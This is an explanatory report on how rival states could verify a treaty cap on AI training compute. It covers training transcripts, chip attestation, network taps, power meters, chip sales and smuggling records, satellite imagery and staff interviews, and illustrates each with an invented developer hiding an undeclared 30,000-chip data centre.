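If the checks work and the transcript passes, the rival has good evidence that this model came from this data, with these settings, in this many steps. Together with a certified random start, that evidence supports a figure for the compute used to train the declared model. If the prover committed to each checkpoint as training went along, the rival also knows the date by which each part of the training was done.

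The transcript doesn't account for the computation behind the training data. A developer could secretly train a model above the compute cap, use it to generate a large amount of text, and train a smaller declared model on that text. The smaller model's transcript would be accurate and would show compute below the cap.

Valid transcripts, however many there are, cannot show that no other run took place. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking declared uses of chips from showing that there are no large undeclared ones, and re-running helps mainly with the first.

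This limits how much a passed check should reassure a rival. Suppose half of all cheating states understate a declared run, and the other half train an undeclared model. Re-runs catch 95 per cent of the understated runs, but 90 per cent of the states with an undeclared model can still produce a clean record. Overall, about 48 per cent of cheating states can produce a clean record. A rival that started out 70 per cent confident of compliance would be 82 per cent confident after seeing a clean record, compared with 71 per cent if it could only read the logs. But a state that expects re-runs has a strong incentive to train an undeclared model instead. If all cheating states did so, the rival's confidence would fall back to 71 per cent.

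A transcript can still make an undeclared run harder to hide if the rival knows how many chips the state has. The declared run accounts for 41.8 million chip-hours. If inspectors count 50,000 chips that were busy for 87 days, another 62.6 million chip-hours need an explanation. The developer might again claim that its declared run was inefficient. The verifier could check this by re-running a segment on the same type of chip and measuring its speed.

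The developer could respond by padding its submitted code with useless calculations that it never performed, so that the declared run seems to have needed more chips than it did. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting the code for padding and checking whether the model is as good as expected for the compute claimed, but they consider padding one of the harder tricks to counter.

A verifier could also look for signs that a data centre's other chips are not training a large model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes testing whether the chips work in small, separate groups. Such groups can answer customers' questions, but training one large model requires chips to keep exchanging results across a much larger group. If a developer could prove that its chips were working in small, separate groups, the verifier could rule out a large training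 run without learning what the chips were computing. The test applies only to data centres the verifier already knows about.

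## Records signed by chips and by monitoring devices

Developers produce training transcripts with software they control, so a verifier has to repeat some of the calculations before it can rely on a transcript. A record would need less checking if it came from equipment that the developer could not tamper with. Many recent AI chips support hardware attestation, in which the chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement about the software it is running. A rival state can rely on the signed statement only if it trusts whoever made the chip and controls the keys.

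### From a built-in key to a signed report

Cloud customers use attestation to check that a rented machine is running the software they asked for. It works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate states that the key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain type.
2. When the chip starts, a small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after. This is secure boot. The chip refuses any system software that lacks an approved signature.
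3. As each program loads, the chip adds it to a running measurement: new measurement = H(old measurement, hash of the program), where H is a hash function. The final value depends on every program and on their order.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs the measurement together with that number, which proves that the report is not an old one.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, the certificate against the manufacturer's public key, and the measurement against the expected value for approved software.

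All of this depends on the permanent start-up program and the manufacturer's signing key. They are the root of trust, so the later signatures are reliable only if both are secure.

The report covers only the software, so the approved software would also have to record the training. Baker and colleagues outline certificates in which chips confirm that a model came from particular code and data. They think secure boot might stop a developer from deleting a certificate or never making one. A developer could still disguise its data or weights so that the software misidentifies them.

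For the invented treaty, the software could count each chip's operations and have the chip sign a daily total, about 3.5×10^19 operations in the declared run. The developer could no longer change a total by editing a log, but it could still withhold some chips' totals.

### Who made the chip and who holds the keys

Nvidia designs its chips in California, has most of them made in Taiwan, and signs their certificates and system software itself. A Chinese verifier reading a report from an American developer's chips therefore relies on a company that must obey American law. The US government could order Nvidia to certify a key held on an ordinary computer, which could then sign reports for a training run that never took place. It could also order Nvidia to approve system software that undercounts. Reports produced either way would pass all five steps.

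| Prover and its chips | What the verifier has to fear | What the prover has to fear |
|---|---|---|
| American developer, Nvidia chips | Washington could have Nvidia sign false certificates or software | Little from its own supplier |
| Chinese developer, Nvidia chips | The developer could tamper with chips it owns | Washington could use the chips to spy on it or disable them |
| Chinese developer, Huawei chips | Beijing could have Huawei sign false certificates or software | Little from its own supplier |

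The same signature can therefore be stronger evidence for one government than for another. Suppose that 10 per cent of cheating developers could forge a clean total without the chip maker's help, and that 60 per cent could if their government might be able to compel the chip maker to help. An honest developer again produces a clean total in 95 per cent of cases. A verifier that was 70 per cent confident of a developer's honesty would, after seeing a clean total, be 96 per cent confident in the first case and 79 per cent in the second. The first case might apply to an American official reading a report from a Chinese developer's Nvidia chips, and the second to a Chinese official reading one from an American developer's.

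Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could revoke the manufacturer's key and approve software in the manufacturer's place. But a rival state would then decide which system software ran on the prover's chips. Requiring both states' signatures would be fairer, though it would not remove doubts about the circuits. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a circuit or changing the layout.

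Physical attacks on commercial secure hardware have succeeded, and a state can work undisturbed on chips it owns. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips would be robust enough. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### The dispute over the H20

In mid-July 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules, to China. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company over possible back doors in the chip. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation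 and supporting proof, according to *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (Xinhua, 2025).

It also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, had told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He then introduced the Chip Security Act that May with the Republican Bill Huizenga. The draft bill was milder than what he had described to Reuters. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that it avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. That might not reassure a Chinese buyer much, since the due process would presumably be under American law.

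Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that such features would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that had a back door for the government and turned out to have serious flaws. Nvidia did support monitoring software that customers knowingly chose to use.

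The regulator published no test showing a back door in the H20, and its complaint suited Beijing, which wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But Nvidia could not prove that no back door existed, because an inspection that finds nothing may have missed one. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 that August. In January 2026, however, China let three of its largest technology companies buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Beijing was apparently willing to let companies compute on American chips, but accepting those chips' signatures as evidence about an American developer would be a larger step.

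Pressure to track chips grew in the United States. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that the company could meet his bill's requirements. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called those requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

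One way to check a chip's location is to send it a random number and time its signed reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone has copied its signing key to another machine.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for proving a chip's identity and location. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records feed audits by the US Commerce Department. The software is openly declared, so it does not confirm the regulator's suspicion of a hidden back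 door or a remote off switch, but it does mean that some foreign customers can no longer keep their chips' locations from the US government. An American auditor can treat Nvidia's keys as a root of trust, but a Chinese official has reason to see them as a means of surveillance.

### A tap that sends out only hashes

Naci Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, does without a chip that both sides trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts its own computers. The only shared parts are simple enough for both to inspect, such as an optical splitter, two strands of glass fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. The system would work as follows:

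1. Splitters copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. A network tap hashes the copy in small batches. Its logic is fixed in its circuits, so it has no software for an attacker to change.
2. The hashes leave the building through the prover's equipment. Both sides store them and note when they arrived.
3. The prover keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a manifest of what each range of hashes contains, such as an answer to a customer or a file transfer.
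4. The verifier later picks hashes at random and sends its choice into the building over a one-way link.
5. The prover takes the matching data into a sealed room in the same building. Computers there check the data against the hashes, repeat the recorded calculation and look for breaches of the treaty.
6. If the computers agree, a very short result leaves the room. After a clean check it might be only the hashes the verifier had picked.

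As with re-running checkpoints, a few hundred random checks are enough to expose cheating on a large scale, however big the data centre is.

The tap belongs to the verifier and handles all the prover's traffic, so the prover has to make sure it doesn't leak anything. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of the tap's output, and the prover checks it by recalculating the hashes. The tap could also hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. To remove any such message, the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, at times the tap cannot control. The prover could use this step to change the hashes, so a third splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the tap for comparison.

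The sealed room works on the same principle. It holds at least three sets of computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No output leaves the room unless the results from all the sets match. If the verifier's set produced a message containing part of the model's weights, the other sets would not produce the same output, and the message would stay in the room.

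These trusted computers have to be very simple, and a simple computer is too slow to run a large model. In Cankaya's design, each side's trusted computer hands the work to a fast, untrusted AI chip. The chip receives the inputs but not the result the prover claimed, so a chip with a back door would lack the information needed to return a false answer that matches the claim. A Chinese verifier could then use Nvidia chips for the heavy computation without relying on Nvidia's signature.

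Arms control engineers have built simpler barriers of this kind. One system, CIVET, analyses radiation readings from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

### Why the building still needs guards

A tap records only what passes through it. A developer could run another cable around it, replace the tap with a copy that sends false hashes, or transmit data by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya therefore assumes that the parties continuously monitor the building's perimeter, the taps' cables, everyone who enters and the equipment they touch. The parties would also use sensors to check for unusual radio and sound signals, and inspectors would examine a random selection of splitters.

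The guards do not have to stop every leak. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden channels below about a thousand bits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. The model weights in the invented treaty take up a terabyte, so smuggling them out at that speed would take about 250 years. The sealed room needs stricter protection, because the verifier's programmable computers handle the prover's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room might hold only three racks of equipment, which are far easier to guard than a whole data centre.

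The states could also build and guard a neutral data centre together, an option included in a brief by the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which the verifier supplies and runs the computers while the prover controls the outer room, blocks signals and searches people as they leave. One shared site would be easier to secure than a sealed room in every data centre. But the prover would have to move its code, data and weights out of its own building, at least in encrypted form. Cankaya's main design avoids this transfer.

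### Training is harder to tap than answering questions

The design suits inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions, because a few hundred chips can share one boundary and every question and answer crosses it. But in training, thousands of chips continually exchange results. In the hypothetical run, each copy of the model has to exchange about a terabyte of gradients at every update.

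If the verifier draws one boundary around the whole cluster, much of this traffic stays inside. The developer could bring the training text in once and train on it several times, so the volume of incoming text would not reveal how many tokens the model processed. Taps on the cables inside the cluster would capture more, but the traffic there is so heavy that the verifier would probably have to sample it at random.

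The re-run also has to match the original. Cankaya has shown, for inference with a 4-billion-parameter model, that software can imitate the order in which a chip adds numbers and reproduce its output exactly, even on a different type of processor. A reader of the draft objected that repeating training exactly requires every part of the software and hardware to behave predictably, and that the cost would push developers towards unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common inference software already repeats its results exactly and that developers want the same stability in training. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

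Cankaya suggests starting with checks on inference and audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. That would be a weak way to start enforcing a compute cap, since auditors can't tell from a finished model how much compute went into it.

### Signed chips, taps and power meters compared

Baker and colleagues treat three layers of verification as separate: built-in chip security, network taps, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power and temperature. Each layer would need other checks to complete it, but a fully developed version could in principle verify compliance without the other two.

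| Layer | What it records | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | The code and data the chip uses | Most detailed view | Depends on the chip's maker; flaws may be permanent |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Separate devices that can fit existing data centres | The fullest coverage requires redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Simple devices that do not have to interfere with the work | Only a rough estimate of the computation |

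A record signed by the chip itself gives the most precise count of the operations performed, but the verifier has the least control over how that count is produced. A verifier can build its own power meter, which gives it the most control, but its count is then the least precise because it must infer the number of operations from the power readings.

Power meters would be useful against the developer that admits to using 50,000 chips but claims they ran inefficiently. When the verifier re-runs a segment to measure its speed, it could also compare the power use with the meters' original readings. If the chips had drawn far more power than the declared work needed, the developer would have to explain why.

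A verifier needs more precise meters when the declared run is closer to the cap. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP and meters were accurate to within 20 per cent, a declared run of 6×10^25 FLOP could be as large as 7.2×10^25, which is still below the cap. A declared run of 9×10^25 could be as large as 1.08×10^26, so the verifier could not tell from the meters whether the developer had complied.

The states would also have to make more devices to get more precise measurements. One sensor per chip would mean 20,000 for the declared run and millions for a whole country. One per rack of 72 chips would mean about 280 for the run, but with larger errors. Taps on encrypted traffic are of little use to a verifier unless the prover shares the key.

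The layers are more useful together because a false manifest would have to match the traffic, the repeated calculations and the power readings. Baker and colleagues add that tampering with chips or sensors requires people, any of whom might reveal it. But the layers are only partly independent, since one corrupt guard could let someone interfere with both the taps and the meters.

### What engineers have built

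Much of the basic equipment already exists. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and telephone companies use taps for court-ordered surveillance. These taps serve an owner or a government that trusts the people who run them. A treaty would need taps that are secure against both the building's owner and the state that receives the hashes.

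Some of the harder parts exist only as prototypes. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable switch to build a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. Cankaya wants the same function fixed in hardware, but nobody has built that version. Engineers are still testing whether passive splitters work reliably at the speeds of AI networks. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At $30,000 a chip, the 20,000 declared chips cost $600 million, so those targets are $60 million and $6 million.

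Two pilots are under way on real AI servers. Amodo is combining network taps with repeated calculations on its rack of Nvidia H200s, using a method that allows for small rounding differences. It is also working on power analysis and ways to prove that a memory is empty. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put instruments on racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. The attackers control the test plan and publish what they find, including failures. This is a good arrangement because a company testing its own security product has little reason to look hard for flaws. Amodo's account of the two pilots gives no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs, so it does not show how well either system works.

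The UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing, a form of on-chip security, to keep data private in a pilot of safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot showed that separate organisations can run a test on such hardware without revealing their secrets to each other, but it did not test whether the hardware could withstand a hostile state trying to break it.

Experts disagree widely about hardware-based verification between states. The United Nations brief reports that the most optimistic expect it to reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic consider it totally impossible. The board expects advanced on-chip methods to take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's AI chips, and would begin with audit trails and self-reporting. The optimists' cost estimate is small for governments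 that already spend billions on AI, so funding the work would make sense even if the pessimists are probably right.

### Telling a fault from a cheat

Checks will sometimes fail in an honest data centre. Chips make silent errors, software can record a wrong setting, and storage can damage a file. Cankaya's draft separates three kinds of failure:

- The prover cannot produce the data, or the data do not match the hash. The prover has failed the check outright.
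- The data match the hash, but repeating the calculation gives a different result. The prover may have described the work falsely, or there may have been a technical fault.
- The computers in the sealed room disagree with one another. No result leaves, and the disagreement itself starts an investigation.

In the second case, investigators could test the chip that did the original work. A faulty chip would probably make more mistakes on calculations with known answers, and its errors would cluster in the jobs it had handled. A false manifest would be more likely to cause failures across many chips.

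The number of failures can also help distinguish falsified records from ordinary errors. If one check in 10,000 fails in tests at an honest data centre, and the verifier makes 1,000 checks a day, the 87-day run would produce about nine failures in total. Falsifying 1 per cent of the records would add about ten failures a day.

Another reader of the draft worried that a cheat could hide among the false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. This would be difficult under a compute cap, because the hypothetical developer has to conceal 60 per cent of its computation. The problem is more serious for a treaty that bans certain uses of AI, because another AI system might have to judge whether an answer broke the rules. It would be likely to raise many false alarms, and even one forbidden answer could matter.

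If honest data centres set off an alarm in half of all months and cheating ones in 95 per cent, a verifier that was initially 70 per cent confident of compliance would still be 55 per cent confident after an alarm. If engineers reduced the false alarm rate at honest data centres to 5 per cent, the verifier's confidence would fall to 11 per cent after the same alarm. The advance testing that Cankaya proposes could therefore determine whether an alarm is worth acting on.

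The verifier might also cause failures on purpose. Its computer in the sealed room could give a wrong answer to block a result, and each choice to do so or not can carry one bit to the outside. With 256 such faults, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on how many faults should trigger an investigation.

The states also have to agree beforehand on what an investigation involves. After an alarm, a cheating prover will blame the equipment, and an honest one may refuse further access because it suspects espionage. If the treaty specifies which records the prover has to show next, who examines them and by what date, an honest prover knows the most it will have to reveal. Baker and colleagues point out that the treaty can also make refusal itself a violation. Cankaya's draft leaves negotiators to decide what the procedure involves.

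### Twenty thousand chips out of fifty thousand

Suppose the invented developer accepts every device described here on the 20,000 chips in its first building. The chips sign accurate totals, the taps send accurate hashes, and the power meter readings are consistent with both. None of this is evidence about the 30,000 chips in the second building, which has no devices because the developer never declared it.

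The devices would still make this cheat harder. The two buildings were training one model together, so they had to exchange gradients. Even a training method that exchanges them only once a day would send a terabyte through the taps each day, an average of about 90 megabits per second. The developer would need an innocent explanation for the traffic that would hold up in a random check.

The developer could avoid the taps by moving the whole forbidden run to the second building. At the same speed per chip, 30,000 chips would pass the treaty's cap after about 96 days and reach 1.5×10^26 FLOP after about 145 days, instead of 87. The devices would delay the run by about two months but not reveal it. To find the second building, the verifier would need other evidence, such as chip sales or electricity use.

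A built-in lock is the only technical measure here that could affect chips the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow themselves down unless they regularly receive a signed licence. If the verifier issued the licences, an undeclared data centre would soon become useless, but a verifier that was a rival state could also shut down the prover's legitimate data centres. Chinese regulators suspected that the H20 had a similar remote off switch.

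Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a few of the prover's own chips issue the licences and the verifier monitors everything those chips send. The verifier would see how many chips had licences but could not refuse a licence. Both states would still have to trust the lock, and the lock would not restrict the 30,000 chips if the developer had bought them before the manufacturer began including it.

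## Sales, power and staff evidence from outside the developer

The hypothetical developer's second building holds 30,000 chips and no monitoring devices. To find it, a rival needs evidence that the developer did not write, such as accounts from the people who sold the chips, supplied the electricity or worked in the building. The rival also has to consider whether the developer's government can make those people change their accounts, which often depends on the country the developer is in.

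| Evidence | Who holds it if the developer is Chinese | Who holds it if the developer is American |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Nvidia and its distributors; Huawei for its own chips | Nvidia and other American firms |
| Foundry output | TSMC in Taiwan for Nvidia; Chinese foundries for Huawei | Mainly TSMC |
| Cloud accounts | Chinese providers; foreign ones for chips rented abroad | Mostly American providers |
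| Electricity use | State-owned grid companies | American utilities, which make some filings public |
| Satellite images | The rival and commercial operators | The rival and commercial operators |
| Staff testimony | People living under Chinese law | People living under American law |

The most useful outside evidence about a Chinese developer that uses American chips is abroad, while American companies hold most of the outside evidence about an American developer. A Chinese verifier would still have a few records at home, because Chinese firms such as Innolight make many of the optical parts that link chips in American data centres. Beijing could ask these firms how many they sold.

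### Counting chips from the seller's side

A chip maker records who bought each shipment so that it can bill the buyer and honour the warranty. It usually does this before anyone suspects the buyer of anything. A verifier can compare those sales with what the prover declares:

unexplained chips = chips sold into the country − chips at declared sites − chips scrapped or re-exported

If Nvidia's records list 50,000 chips delivered to a developer that declares only 20,000, the developer has to account for the other 30,000. Editing its own logs would not hide the gap, because Nvidia also has a record of the sale.

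An American official can give Nvidia's list of sales to a Chinese developer more weight than anything the developer writes. Beijing cannot edit the list, and the official can subpoena Nvidia, question its sales staff and prosecute anyone who falsified an export document. Courts and penalties support the record, as they do for a domestic regulator, but here they apply to the seller instead of the developer. A Chinese official reading Nvidia's list of sales to an American developer has none of these advantages, and Washington could order changes to that list. Each verifier therefore has good reason to prefer records that its own firms keep.

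*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A developer can spread training over many small sites, and a hidden site may be hard to find, but only a few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors would register chips at the factory, count those already installed, and use visits and cameras to check that none leave.

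Weapons exports provide a precedent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the Blue Lantern programme, in which American officials check foreign buyers before and after a shipment. Checks after delivery require the host government's permission.

### Where the seller's list stops

A sales record reliably shows only a chip's first buyer. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 it could not find would have been enough for the invented developer's entire forbidden run.

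Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Nvidia also has an interest in the answer, since Megaspeed was one of its biggest customers in the region. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". But Grunewald reports that Nvidia is investigating Huang over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of being a Chinese spy. Dent (2026) writes in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on smuggling. A seller that can be punished for lying may still not look hard for diverted chips.

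*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the best recent estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Epoch measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed. Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch adjusted that figure for false allegations and undetected cases, then made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about a third of China's computing power, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

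That range is more than 40 times the 30,000 chips in the second building, so a verifier comparing national totals would never notice them. Serial numbers are more useful. If inspectors at a declared site in China find a chip that Nvidia sold to a company in Thailand, they know it was diverted and which buyer to investigate.

Customs records can also reveal diversion, because two countries record the same shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Differences in how the countries classify goods might explain part of the gap, but $3.2 billion is a large amount to attribute to classification. Interceptions are small by comparison. Malaysia stopped one shipment of AI servers worth $12.2 million,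 which the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

In this case the Chinese figure was more revealing, even though Beijing controls it. Selling these chips is legal in China, so importers there had little reason to hide them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also traced restricted chips to Chinese universities and other buyers with the help of Chinese government records. Under a compute treaty, Beijing would have a reason to withhold or alter such records, so they would be weaker evidence.

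### Chips rented abroad and chips made at home

Some of the chips that Chinese developers use never enter China. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A treaty that counted only the chips on a state's territory would miss those its developers rent abroad.

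The cloud provider's accounts could cover rented chips. Renting 30,000 chips for 87 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $125 million, and both the provider and its bank would record the payments. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware, but they expect cheats to use shell companies. A provider's address is also weak evidence of who controls it. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of the company's directors were based in China.

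On 16 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Licence applications should give American officials more records of who is buying the chips, though it is too early to know how accurate those records will be.

American firms have no sales records for chips made in China. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. A B300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so Huawei's output would be between 150,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. That is small beside American production, but the gap between the low and high ends of the estimate is about eight times the size of the second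 building. Huawei and its Chinese foundries know the true figure, and Beijing controls what they disclose.

Foundry records outside China also have gaps. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. A Chinese design company had ordered a matching chip from TSMC, whose order book listed the customer but not the end user. TSMC suspended shipments to that company.

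Analysts can check an estimate of a country's total AI computing capacity by calculating it in a second way. One analyst counted China's supply of chips and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that figure estimated how much computing China's AI industry needed and arrived at 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that both estimates could be wrong and match by chance. Even if both are right, 30,000 H100s are only about 1 per cent of the total, and that share will shrink because new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

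### What 70 megawatts looks like from outside

A building full of chips needs a great deal of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Suppose each chip in the invented run draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Over 87 days, or 2,088 hours, the figures are:

| | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Average power | 28 MW | 70 MW |
| Energy over 87 days | 58 GWh | 146 GWh |
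| Training compute | 6×10^25 FLOP | 1.5×10^26 FLOP |

Both columns give about 10^15 FLOP per watt-hour. At that rate, the treaty's cap of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 97 GWh, or an average of 47 MW over the whole period. A foreign observer who underestimated the true 70 MW by 30 per cent would get 49 MW, which is still above the cap. The estimate can therefore be quite rough, provided it covers all the chips and they were all training the same model.

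Whether anyone abroad could make such an estimate depends mainly on where the chips are.

| Location of the 50,000 chips | What a foreign observer could see |
|---|---|
| One separate building, declared as 28 MW | Cooling equipment and a substation far too large for the declaration |
| 20,000 in a declared building and 30,000 in another | A declared building that matches its declaration, and what looks like an ordinary 42 MW data centre |
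| Part of a 1,000 MW campus | Almost nothing, since the extra 42 MW is about 4 per cent of the total |
| Underground or inside a power station | Probably nothing |

In the first case, satellite images would give the rival strong grounds for a question. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can show details smaller than a metre, which is enough to identify cooling units. Infrared images can also show whether the equipment is giving off heat. But an image shows only the equipment's size or its heat on one day, not the energy used over 87 days. The developer could reply that it had built a larger site for later expansion, and only repeated thermal images or a meter would test that claim.

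Thermal images have already contradicted a public statement about an AI data centre. In 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at xAI's site there were running. An environmental group then had the site photographed from the air in infrared, and the images showed heat coming from 33 of them. A rival state could not normally fly a plane over such a site, and fewer satellites can take pictures that sharp in infrared than in visible light.

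Power is weak evidence in the second case, the one in the invented treaty. The second building, at 42 MW, is visible, but so are many other data centres of that size, and their electricity use doesn't show whose model they are training. National statistics don't help either, because its 88 gigawatt-hours over 87 days would be roughly one part in 27,000 of the electricity China uses in that time, at about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year.

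Grid data for a single site would be much better evidence, but in China state-owned companies hold it. Wasil and colleagues assume that a rival would have to get this data by espionage or by putting its own devices on the grid. A developer that generates its own power leaves no record with the grid.

Even an accurate reading of 70 MW doesn't show what the chips were doing, because chips used to answer customers' questions also draw power. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell training from other work by power use if a state were trying to disguise the training. The reading also wouldn't expose a developer that declares all 50,000 chips and blames inefficiency.

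Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement because a determined state could evade them. But they point out that evasion creates other evidence. A state might hide a data centre under water, but only a few companies have built one there, and their staff would know about it. A treaty could also make evasion itself a breach, as nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow did by barring each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them.

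### Staff who talk to a foreign inspector

The people who build and run a data centre know things that no image can show. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. These totals probably leave out most builders, guards and suppliers.

The three main studies of verification between states all favour using evidence from staff, but with varying confidence. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, partly because they have strong precedents. Wasil and colleagues warn that rewards and legal protection may not be enough, because a government can block its citizens from contacting the verifier. Baker and colleagues consider staff evidence the layer of verification that states could set up soonest, but call its reliability unclear because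 it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Their caution seems justified when the state itself is cheating and can choose who works on the project.

They also have the most detailed plan for getting round state suppression. The treaty would oblige the developer to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby office that the verifier controls and has secured, because encrypted messages are not enough if the state has cameras behind an employee's desk or spyware on their computer. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody outside could tell who had reported something.

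During the visit, the employee would read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. The computer would hold the prover's confidential files, so representatives of both sides would watch the employee but not the screen. The verifier would take only a hash from the computer, to confirm that the employee had read the same declaration the government filed.

Showing employees the declaration is the most valuable part of the plan, because many more people can contradict a specific declaration than know about a plot to break the treaty. An engineer in the second building, for example, might not know that the treaty had been broken but would know that the building existed.

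In the earlier calculation, 40 frightened insiders each had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting, which gave only about a 4 per cent chance of any report. If private visits raise each person's chance to 1 per cent, the chance of a report rises to 33 per cent. If 300 people can contradict the declaration, it rises to 95 per cent. These chances are invented, but they show why a cheating state would keep the crew small and stop its members from learning what the others do. That becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

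Staff who speak to inspectors also need protection after the visit. Baker and colleagues suggest offering asylum, which matters more than a reward to someone accusing their own government. Both governments would have to agree on which questions inspectors may ask, or employees could give away trade secrets. After an interview, the developer could ask its staff what the inspectors had wanted to know. This protects its secrets but also gives it an excuse to question the staff.

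Private interviews may achieve little when people are afraid, as in Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists alone or abroad. Many scientists refused to speak without a witness or a tape recorder, and no interview took place abroad before the invasion. Iraq turned out to have no active programme to build the weapons the inspectors were looking for, so the scientists' reluctance was not evidence of one.

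### Planted witnesses and false accusers

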